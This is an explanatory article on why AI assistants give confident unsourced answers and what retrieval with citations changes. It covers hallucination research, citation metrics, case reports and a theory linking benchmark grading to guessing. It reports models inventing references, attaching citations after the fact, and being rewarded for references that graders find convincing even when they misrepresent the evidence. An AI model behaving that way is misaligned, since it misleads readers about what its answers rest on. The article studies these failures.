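# Why AI assistants give confident answers without sources, and what retrieval with citations changes

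## How an assistant answers from memory and how it answers from retrieved sources

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for recipes and computer code, and also for advice they would otherwise get from a specialist, for example about the side effects of a drug, the consequences of a new tax or the likely impacts of a wind farm on the land around it. An assistant can answer from what it learned in training, without searching or being given documents, which researchers call a closed-book answer. It can also find relevant documents first, use their text to write the answer and link to them. Researchers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

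### Answers from memory

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and computing again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts.

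Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as the stage in which a base model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text. A base model can only continue text. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico gives the example of a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model treats the message as a passage to extend, because nothing marks it as part of a conversation. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward the kinds of reply that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

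In ordinary use, a model's parameters stay fixed after training, and a closed-book answer draws on what they hold. Engineers call this store parametric memory. It has no entries to look up and no record of which document the model learned each thing from. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) illustrated this memory with BART, a model of 400 million parameters. Given the words "The Sun", BART completed the title of the novel *The Sun Also Rises* with no document to copy from.

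The same procedure goes wrong when the facts are obscure. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and university, and every title and year was wrong. They then asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew the date, and got three wrong dates. They argue that this happens partly because training and testing reward guessing over giving no answer.

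A plausible but false statement of this kind is a hallucination. Studies use the term differently, which matters when comparing them. Kalai and colleagues note that some researchers apply it to any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many of the rest also count uncertain replies as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues would exclude those replies because, unlike a confident error, an expression of doubt warns the reader.

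Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives each of many answers an 80% probability of being right, about 80% of them are right. Useful abstention depends on at least rough calibration, because a system can withhold the answers most likely to be wrong only if its confidence in them is lower.

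Some errors from memory can be fixed without a search. Kim and colleagues propose a simple test of rewording the question without adding hints. If some rewording or change of settings brings out the right answer, the fact was already in the model's parameters, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If nothing does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. Correcting a confabulation probably requires outside documents or new training, and even then it is the hardest error to repair. About ten rewordings are enough for stable labels. Most of the papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge had not run this test.

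### Answers from retrieved sources

When a search tool is switched on, the model can issue a search command before it answers. Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool* lists recent events, current prices, details of organisations or people that may have changed, and explicit requests as reasons for Claude to search. Claude answers directly when the question concerns established facts or the fundamentals of science. A question about a wind farm's impacts could lead to either response, since the effect of turbines on bats looks like settled science, while the surveys of a particular hillside are recent and local. The developer's standing instructions can also affect whether the model searches, and assistants differ greatly in how often they do.

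Next the model writes the search queries, rarely using the user's question word for word. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, send a narrower query about one named compound. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same shortening in conversations donated by users of four assistants. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than about 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. If the shortened query leaves out a condition, such as a country, a species or a patient's age, the search no longer takes it into account.

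A retriever then ranks documents against the query. Keyword retrieval scores a document by the query words it contains. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones and adjusts for document length. Engineers call this sparse retrieval because it represents each document as a very long list of word weights, nearly all of them zero. It is good at matching exact strings, such as the Latin name of a bat or the reference number of a planning application.

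Dense retrieval works on meaning. An encoder, itself a small language model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and training pushes the vectors of a question and a relevant passage together. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed all the vectors in advance. For a question x and a passage z, their retriever sets

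p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) ),

where q(x) is the question's vector and d(z) the passage's. The larger the product of the two, the higher the passage ranks. A query about birds hitting turbines can in this way find a passage on "avian collision mortality" with which it has no word in common. Hybrid retrieval runs a keyword search and a dense search and merges the two rankings. An assistant that searches the open web usually leaves all this to a search engine, which in the donated conversations returned on average between 5 pages per query (DeepSeek) and 14 (ChatGPT).

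The system then adds the retrieved text to the prompt. The simplest design joins the passages to the question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used this design with both BM25 and a dense retriever called Contriever. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once, limits how much can be added. Basic search in Claude loads every result into that window. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs a short program that filters out irrelevant material.

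The model then writes its answer word by word as before, but the probability of each word now depends on the passages as well as the question. Its parameters have not changed, and information stored in them can still enter the answer. Lewis and colleagues measured this on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, their system still got 11.8% of the questions right, while a system that could only copy from the passages would have got none. A single paragraph can therefore mix retrieved claims with remembered ones, and a reader can't tell from the prose which are which.

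An assistant that answers from retrieved sources adds citations at or near the end of the process. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that write citations along with the text from systems that draft the answer first and then find sources for it. Either way, the reader sees a link beside a sentence. Google's documented format for its Gemini models records where each cited stretch of the answer starts and ends and which web address goes with it. Anthropic's format also includes up to 150 characters of the cited page.

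Lewis and colleagues (2020) gave RAG its name and trained the retriever's question encoder and the writing model together. Their system answered 44.5% of Natural Questions exactly, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison, which was far larger. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and it then composed an answer from its quotations. It learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. The references were partly meant to help the people who graded the answers, who could check a claim against a passage instead of researching it from scratch. Nakano and colleagues recognized that this rewards a model for picking references that graders find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

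### What to ask of a cited answer

A link beside a sentence raises several separate questions, and a good result on one says little about the others.

Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no retrieval, commonly cited pages that did not exist, with broken links and invented titles. Search has made this rare. Of the web addresses that four assistants cited, Amani and colleagues classed 1–2% as hallucinated.

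Citation support means that the cited page states or implies the claim attached to it. Other papers use the terms fidelity, attribution or groundedness, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses citation correctness. A claim is unsupported if its source does not back it or if it has no source.

A claim may be true even when no source supports it. A supported claim may also be false because, as Wallat and colleagues point out, an answer can correctly cite a document that is itself mistaken.

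A page can contain the sentence an assistant needs and still be an unsuitable source. For a medical question, the assistant should rely on a clinical guideline rather than a personal blog, even if both contain that sentence. In an early example, WebGPT was asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, and it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. This was one of several cases in which it had drawn on an unreliable page. OpenAI now advises users to check that a source supports the answer, check its date, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters.

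A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited document in writing the claim, rather than attaching the citation afterwards. Wallat and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is asked for Germany's capital, retrieves a document stating that it is Berlin, and answers "Berlin" with a citation to that document. The citation is faithful if the document produced the answer, but "post-rationalized" if the model answered from parametric memory and then matched the answer to a document that agreed. The reader sees the same text in both cases. Their formal definition of faithfulness requires that the document was among those retrieved, that it supports the statement, and that it had a causal effect on the statement, so a cited document can support a statement without the citation being faithful.

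A reader who opens the link can check that the source exists, that it supports the claim and, with some knowledge of the field, that it is suitable. Checking faithfulness, meaning whether the answer actually came from the cited source, takes an experiment on the model. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) reports such an experiment and estimates that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. An unfaithful citation hardly matters for an answer like "Berlin", but it matters more in law or medicine, where the documents are long and a reader who cannot easily verify support may take the citation as evidence of where the answer came from.

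### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) define two measures of how well citations support a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of the answer's claims that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of its citations that support the claim they are attached to. They expect a source for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones.

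The following list of a wind farm's impacts is invented, as are its sources A to F.

| Invented claim | Cites | Content of the cited pages | Fully backed? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine blades will kill some bats. | A, B | Each supports the whole claim | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Access roads will damage peat and muddy the streams. | C, D | C covers only the peat, D only the streams | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
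| House prices nearby will fall by 10%. | E | Predicts a fall but gives no figure | No | 0 of 1 |
| Turbine noise will disturb sleep in the village. | F | Discusses only moving shadows | No | 0 of 1 |
| Construction will bring temporary jobs. | none | – | No | – |

The citations back two of the five claims, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Sources C, D and E each support only part of a claim. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a partial source counts if the citations together cover the whole claim and none of them does so alone, so C and D count but E doesn't.

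The claim about jobs lowers recall even though it may well be true. Deleting the last three claims would raise both scores to 100% but make the list less informative. Neither score reflects impacts missing from the list, though such an omission could be the most serious kind of error for someone planning a wind farm.

Recall also depends on the unit counted. Liu and colleagues count sentences, but *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) objects that a sentence often holds several claims. Splitting the peat and the streams into separate claims, each with its own source, raises recall in the example to 3/6, or 50%, with no change in what the sources support. Saxena and colleagues use "recall" differently, to mean the share of the citations in a reference list that the system found.

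Grading by hand is slow, so researchers automate it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for cited text, which uses a model trained to test whether one passage implies another. Because that model could not recognise partial support, ALCE gave lower precision scores than human graders did. Many newer studies use an LLM judge, a general language model that grades other models' output, and check a sample of its grades against human ones. The reliability of these judges depends on the task. Those used by Amani and colleagues agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on whether a page supported a claim, but when scoring the quality of whole answers out of five, they came within one point of the human score in only 67–77% of cases.

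## Case reports: lists of impacts written from memory and then checked

In an environmental impact assessment, planners work out the consequences of a proposed project, such as a road or a wind farm, before anyone decides whether to build it. Bond, Cilliers and colleagues (2024), in *Using an Artificial intelligence chatbot to critically review the scientific literature*, tested how much of a literature review in this field a chatbot could do. In 2023 they asked GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, what issues arise when assessors use AI, then looked for published evidence for each item in its answer.

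Their paper is a case report, a detailed account of one use of one model. A case report can show that a failure happens and how, but not how often. It also can't show whether a search would have prevented the failure, because nobody repeated the task with search for comparison. The oldest cases, from 2023 and 2024, also come from models that answered without search. The version of GPT-4 that Bond and colleagues used was trained on text up to September 2021 and couldn't look anything up, so its answers are weak evidence of how an assistant that searches first would perform.

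### Looking for evidence after the list

GPT-4 listed twelve issues, each explained in a sentence or two, with no citations. They included poor data, opaque models, over-reliance by decision-makers, the loss of expert intuition, job losses and gaps in the law. Each reads like something a specialist might have written. On transferability, for instance, GPT-4 wrote that a model developed for one region may need more training before it works in another.

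The researchers kept GPT-4's first answer and asked it for the evidence for each of the twelve issues. It responded with more headings of the same kind, some of which repeated items already on the list. Its evidence for a loss of expert intuition included "ethical and cultural sensitivity", although ethics was already a separate issue. It gave "public perception and trust" as evidence for both over-reliance on AI and ethical problems.

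Under other headings, GPT-4 referred to evidence without identifying any. It offered "case studies" as evidence for four issues and "scientific literature" for ten. Under data quality, it wrote that numerous studies had shown how models trained on poor data go wrong, but it named none. Bond and colleagues classed these entries as "bullshit", which some scholars use as a philosophical term, and deleted them. When they asked GPT-4 for proper citations, it produced only questionable ones. The model had no record of its sources, so it answered with text that resembles a discussion of evidence.

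For real references, the researchers used Elicit, a tool that searches academic papers and summarises what it finds. They asked it for evidence that over-reliance on AI is an issue in environmental impact assessment. Elicit's summary began with the claim that the papers suggest it is, then described four of them. These covered the paradox of using an energy-hungry technology to solve ecological problems, the greenhouse gas emissions of AI, software that supports environmental decisions, and the use of AI to compare the environmental practices of small and large companies. Bond and colleagues read all four and found that none directly linked AI to impact assessment, and that any support for the claim was very indirect at best. The papers exist, so this was a failure of citation support, and it happened even though Elicit retrieves documents.

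They therefore searched in four steps, moving to the next when the previous one had not produced enough. The following counts come from their record of where they found each reference. A reference that appears under two issues counts twice.

| Step | Search | Issues that got their first usable reference here | References found here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The follow-up question, typed into Elicit | 5 | 5 |
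| 2 | Set keywords in Elicit | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The same keywords in Scopus or Google Scholar | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | The researchers' own search terms, in any of the three | 7 | 26 |

One other reference was a paper the researchers already knew. So the first search produced a usable reference for five of the twelve issues. Usable references for the other seven were found only after people who knew the field devised their own searches.

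Even these figures are generous, because the researchers broadened their searches as they went. GPT-4's list included the possibility that AI could eliminate jobs in routine parts of impact assessment. The search for references to support this claim combined "economic and social impacts" with "artificial intelligence" but left out impact assessment. It found works on AI in general, including a 1985 article about Canada. The list also included the risk that data breaches could expose sensitive information about places and communities. Judging by its title, the paper cited for that risk is about privacy when conservation scientists use data from social media. References like these show that a general worry exists in the literature, but not that the problem has occurred in impact assessment or how serious it would be.

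One of the four papers that did not support the claim about over-reliance later served as a reference for three other issues, including data quality. A paper can support some claims and not others, so finding one that looks relevant shows little until someone has read it to check the specific claim.

The journal's reviewers objected that Bond and colleagues had looked for references that confirmed each item on a finished list, because that kind of search misses counter-evidence. Suppose ten studies have measured house prices near wind farms, and two found a fall while eight found no change. Someone who starts from the sentence "house prices nearby will fall" and looks for support will find the two, cite them and stop. Both citations are real and support the sentence, so citation recall and precision are perfect. The person would find the other eight studies only by searching with an open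 question about how wind farms affect house prices.

Bond and colleagues conceded that they were "guilty" of not searching for counter-evidence. They regarded this as a lapse in ordinary research practice, which a person could also commit without a chatbot. That is fair, although starting with a finished list makes the lapse easier, because the conclusions are there before any reading has begun. They also maintained that their checks gave them confidence in the twelve issues. This argument is weaker, because the reviewers had called those same checks one-sided.

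The wording of the question had a similar effect at the start. The researchers asked about "issues" and got twelve drawbacks, and they acknowledged that they had never asked about benefits.

They submitted the paper three and a half days after starting work, faster than any of them had gone from idea to finished text before. The exchanges with ChatGPT and Elicit took little of that time. They spent most of their effort finding evidence for what GPT-4 had written. There is no conventional review to compare it with, so we can't tell whether starting from the literature would have taken longer or led to a different list.

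### Ratings of plausibility

Other researchers have graded lists of impacts without looking for evidence. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) tests whether models can anticipate the harms of new AI technologies. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) gives a shorter account with the same ratings.

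The researchers extracted descriptions of AI technologies, and the negative impacts reported with them, from news articles that 266 outlets published between 2020 and 2023. They set aside 514 descriptions for the test. They gave GPT-4 each description and asked it to write one negative impact in one sentence, with no articles or search tool to consult. Three other models did the same task, two of them after extra training on the impacts from the news.

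The researchers then rated 511 of GPT-4's 514 impacts "very plausible", three "somewhat plausible" and none implausible. The four models together produced 1,934 sentences that counted as negative impacts, and none got the lowest plausibility rating.

The rating scale explains much of this result, because the researchers used it to rate how reasonable it is to conclude that an impact "could happen". One description concerned Neuralink, a company developing a brain chip that might help people with disabilities to walk, see and communicate. GPT-4 wrote that hackers might gain access to users' private thoughts, which the researchers rated very plausible. Mistral-7B, a smaller model, wrote that someone might misuse the technology for mind control, which they still rated somewhat plausible.

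Almost any harm could happen, and a rater can agree that it could without knowing whether it ever has, how often, or to whom. The rating would be the same whether a hundred studies had documented the harm or nobody had looked for it. The rating also can't identify hallucinations, which are plausible by definition. The researchers proposed the models as a brainstorming aid to support, not replace, the people who assess a technology. They did not present the ratings as evidence that the impacts are real. A plausible guess is useful in brainstorming, but a planner who asks an assistant for the likely impacts of a project gets the same kind of sentences and may well read them as findings.

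Rating each sentence separately also doesn't show what the answers leave out. Economic impacts made up 25% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 10% of the impacts in the news articles used for the test. The safety of autonomous vehicles and drones made up about 1% of the news impacts, and GPT-4 never mentioned it. Given a description of driverless cars, GPT-4 wrote about professional drivers losing their jobs, while the version of Mistral-7B with extra training wrote about accidents. Each model could name only one impact per description, so GPT-4 might have included accidents in a longer list. News coverage is also a rough standard for what matters. Still, all of GPT-4's impacts were at least somewhat plausible, and together they left out a danger that most people would think of first.

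Comparison with human judgement is a somewhat harder test, because the humans can disagree. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score local climate policies, mostly on how they would affect residents' quality of life. They compared the resulting ranking with one based on scores from students and a few faculty members, who had received background information but were not experts. The two rankings roughly agreed, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4's scores could serve as a starting point for public discussion. They chose this comparison partly because published evidence on the subject is thin. But a widespread mistake about a policy may affect both sets of scores, and their agreement would then seem to confirm it.

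### Expert grading in life cycle assessment

Life cycle assessment adds up the environmental effects of a product from its raw materials to its disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 22 short tasks from this field, without search, tools or documents. Seventeen practitioners wrote 168 reviews of the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers asked for reviewers with at least five years' experience but relied on self-reported experience.

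The reviewers judged that 37% of the responses contained inaccurate or misleading information. The rate was 25% for the three best models and 62.5% for the worst, DeepSeek-r1. DeepSeek's result may partly reflect the survey's layout, which did not separate the model's reasoning from its answer and confused some reviewers. Reviewers could answer only yes or no, so one mistake in a good response was enough for a yes. Comments from a trial round suggest that some reviewers also said yes to accurate answers that were badly explained or formatted. Elsewhere in the paper, Donaldson and colleagues say that around one in five answers had factual errors.

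Reviewers also scored each answer from 1 to 4 for scientific accuracy and for the quality of its explanation. Seven of the eleven models scored higher for explanation than for accuracy. Google's Gemma 3 scored lowest for accuracy, at 2.1, but its 2.7 for explanation was about the same as the scores of models with far more accurate answers. With so few reviews per model, most of these gaps are within the margin of error, but they suggest that a clear explanation is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

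Life cycle assessment often has no single right answer, which is part of the difficulty. Published estimates of the emissions from bioenergy run from −56 to 163 grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule, depending on what the analyst includes and what they assume about the soil. Bioenergy could therefore be removing greenhouse gases from the air or be a considerable source of them. If an assistant gives one figure from memory, the reader can't tell which assumptions produced it, whereas a cited study would state them. The same uncertainty affects the grading. Few answers had more than one reviewer, so Donaldson and colleagues could not measure how far the experts agreed.

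Some of the tasks asked for citations. Donaldson and colleagues define hallucination broadly, as unfaithful or nonsensical content, but they measured it by citations because an expert can check those objectively. Reviewers classed each citation as correct and relevant, real but irrelevant, non-existent or impossible to access. For some models, the rate of invented citations reached 40%. Reviewers found none from the Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Amazon models, but the samples were small, and the researchers conclude only that the true rate for these four is probably below about 10%. The formula printed in the paper also counts correct citations instead of invented ones. This looks like a slip in the write-up, but it is another reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

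### Invented references in published work

A reference is especially hard to produce from memory, because the author, title and journal can each be likely without belonging to the same paper. Training also tends to reward guessing over leaving a blank. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers asked models for references. Between 19.9% and 91.4% of the results were hallucinated, depending on the model and the date.

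In those experiments, no one screened the model's output before it was counted. To find out how many invented references get past human authors and into the scientific literature, Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and the rest came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

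A program first looked up the cited titles in two large academic databases and matched 95.1% of them. The researchers then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, such as news stories, and to correct titles the software had misread. This left 1.54% without a match. A final search in Google Scholar reduced that share further.

Some references failed to match for innocent reasons, such as a typing error or an obscure journal, even before chatbots existed. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues count only the rise above the earlier level as hallucinated, so their method estimates a total for the literature but does not identify which references a model invented. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending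 the trend to the end of the year gave an estimate of 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

The true number is probably higher, since the method checks only whether a title exists. It misses real titles listed with the wrong authors and real papers that do not support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider such unsupported claims more common than invented references and harder to detect.

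The invented references are spread thinly over many papers, which suggests that authors accept a model's references without checking every one. Journals do not catch many of them either. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication, and 85.3% of those references remained in the published version. When an invented reference named real scientists, they tended to be prominent, with 58% more citations than the scientists named in comparable real references. Well-known names presumably appear most often in a model's training data.

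Some of these references may not have come from closed-book answers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and automated research assistants may explain the delay. Assistants that search still give some broken links. The audit has no record of which tool each author used.

The same doubt applies to the best-known case of 2026. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents, with examples of organisations that it said were using them. KPMG withdrew the report the following June, after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that its claims about them were wrong (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*).

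GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found the errors. According to its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only five of the report's 45 citations were accurate. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors. But according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the *Financial Times* verified them, and every organisation named disputed the report's claims about it.

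KPMG's spokesperson said that the firm expects its people to validate content and verify sources, but that does not explain how the errors arose. Going Concern's *KPMG redefines excellence in the age of AI by using AI* quotes GPTZero's best guess, which is that someone asked an AI research tool for suitable case studies, the tool mixed up its sources and exaggerated them, and nobody checked the result. The citations fit this account. Most were loose paraphrases of real sources, often missing the web address or the correct authors, and only some had no original at all. A tool that found real pages and misreported them could easily produce such citations. If GPTZero is right, the errors in the KPMG report came mainly from retrieval with citations rather than from an answer written from memory.

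GPTZero had already found invented citations in work by two of KPMG's three main competitors, Deloitte and Ernst & Young. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported the same problem in several publications by the third, PwC.

Errors in such reports can spread, because people and AI systems treat large consulting firms as credible sources and repeat what they publish. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls these repeated errors "secondary hallucinations". Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works that other papers cite. A growing number of these entries match no real publication, so a person or AI assistant that looks up an invented reference there may find an entry that appears to confirm it.

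## Theory: why training produces confident answers

The most developed explanation of why models so often invent a reference or a birthday instead of saying they don't know comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, who released it in 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* the following April. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. They also argue that later training fails to remove these errors because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining for a simplified setting, but the claim about grading is an argument about incentives, with less direct evidence.

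### From writing statements to judging them

A language model can make errors even if it is trained only on true statements. Such a model could avoid all errors by answering every question with "I don't know" or by reciting its training text word for word. But neither approach achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of language in general, including text outside the training set. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that comes close to this goal must make errors, by relating writing to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

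"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For birthdays, V contains the right date for each person and E contains the other 364. The training text follows a probability distribution p that includes no errors. The trained model is a second distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

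For the easier task, imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the training distribution and half picked at random from the errors. Any language model can sort this pile without further training. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

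err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof covers both ways the model can sort a statement wrongly. When the model labels an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in sorting. When the model labels a valid statement as an error, it has given that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must still write statements from this low-probability group about as often as they occur in the training distribution. The valid statements in the group have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the group's probability goes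 to errors.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is 1%. The ratio |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%. Then at least 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 1% = 18.7% of the birthdays it writes are wrong.

Pretraining keeps δ small because it minimises cross-entropy loss, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the real text. If a model wrote statements above the threshold too often, scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor would reduce the loss, and training usually finds improvements that simple. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so, which fits this account.

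The bound therefore doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished assistant. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do arithmetic and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but its output would poorly match the distribution of ordinary text. Post-training can make a model behave somewhat more like that program.

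### Facts that appear once

The expected number of errors depends on how hard the sorting is. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so training on a million of them doesn't help a model predict another person's. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from how often each fact appears in the training data.

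They use Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose an ecologist catches 100 bats, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. By Turing's estimate, the next bat has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet caught, since many species caught only once suggest that many others were missed.

For facts, the equivalent figure is the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples that contain the only answer to their question. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

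err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The accuracy of this approximation depends on the size of the training data. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract roughly half a percentage point each, leaving 19% before subtracting δ. With a million examples, the term containing N alone subtracts 12 points. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can have an error rate barely above the singleton rate, which rules out a much higher minimum for this setting.

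The theorem uses the singleton rate to estimate how many facts were missing from the training data. It doesn't claim that models get wrong the facts that appeared there once. A base model matches its training text, which usually follows "was born on" with a date, so it supplies a date even for someone whose birthday wasn't in the data. The capitals of countries appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

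In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Their simplest models were trained on 10,000 records of films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. These models chose each item based only on the one before, so they could join a real film to the wrong director. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

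That is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest. It is still consistent with the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose too. But the rule that a model will get at least 20% of facts wrong if 20% appear only once in training is reliable only for a well-calibrated model. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as few as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. They found the same general pattern when they trained larger language models on short biographies. The journal lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match two of the theory's authors, so the review was hardly independent of the theory being tested.

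Invented references fit the theorem less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times in training data, which includes personal pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models have invented references on a large scale. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They give letter counting as a clearer example. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, partly because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right.

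The theorem also covers only some of the questions a planner might ask about a wind farm. Unlike a stranger's birthday, the general claim that turbines kill bats appears in many documents. The number of bats that died at one site in one year is more like a birthday, because it may appear in only one survey report.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. They got three different wrong answers, including a closed-end investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three assistants had had extensive post-training, which is supposed to prevent such errors.

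Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who thinks an answer has probability p of being right expects p points for writing it and zero for leaving a blank, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know".

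Most tests of language models work like this exam. Of ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues took from influential leaderboards, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer with some factual errors can earn 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user earns 3 or 4. Admitting ignorance may therefore still score worse than a partly false answer.

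Two OpenAI models show this effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors.

### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

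The remedy is an old one from human exams, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which would correspond to a threshold of 67%.) The table compares this rule with ordinary grading. Abstaining earns zero under both.

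| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
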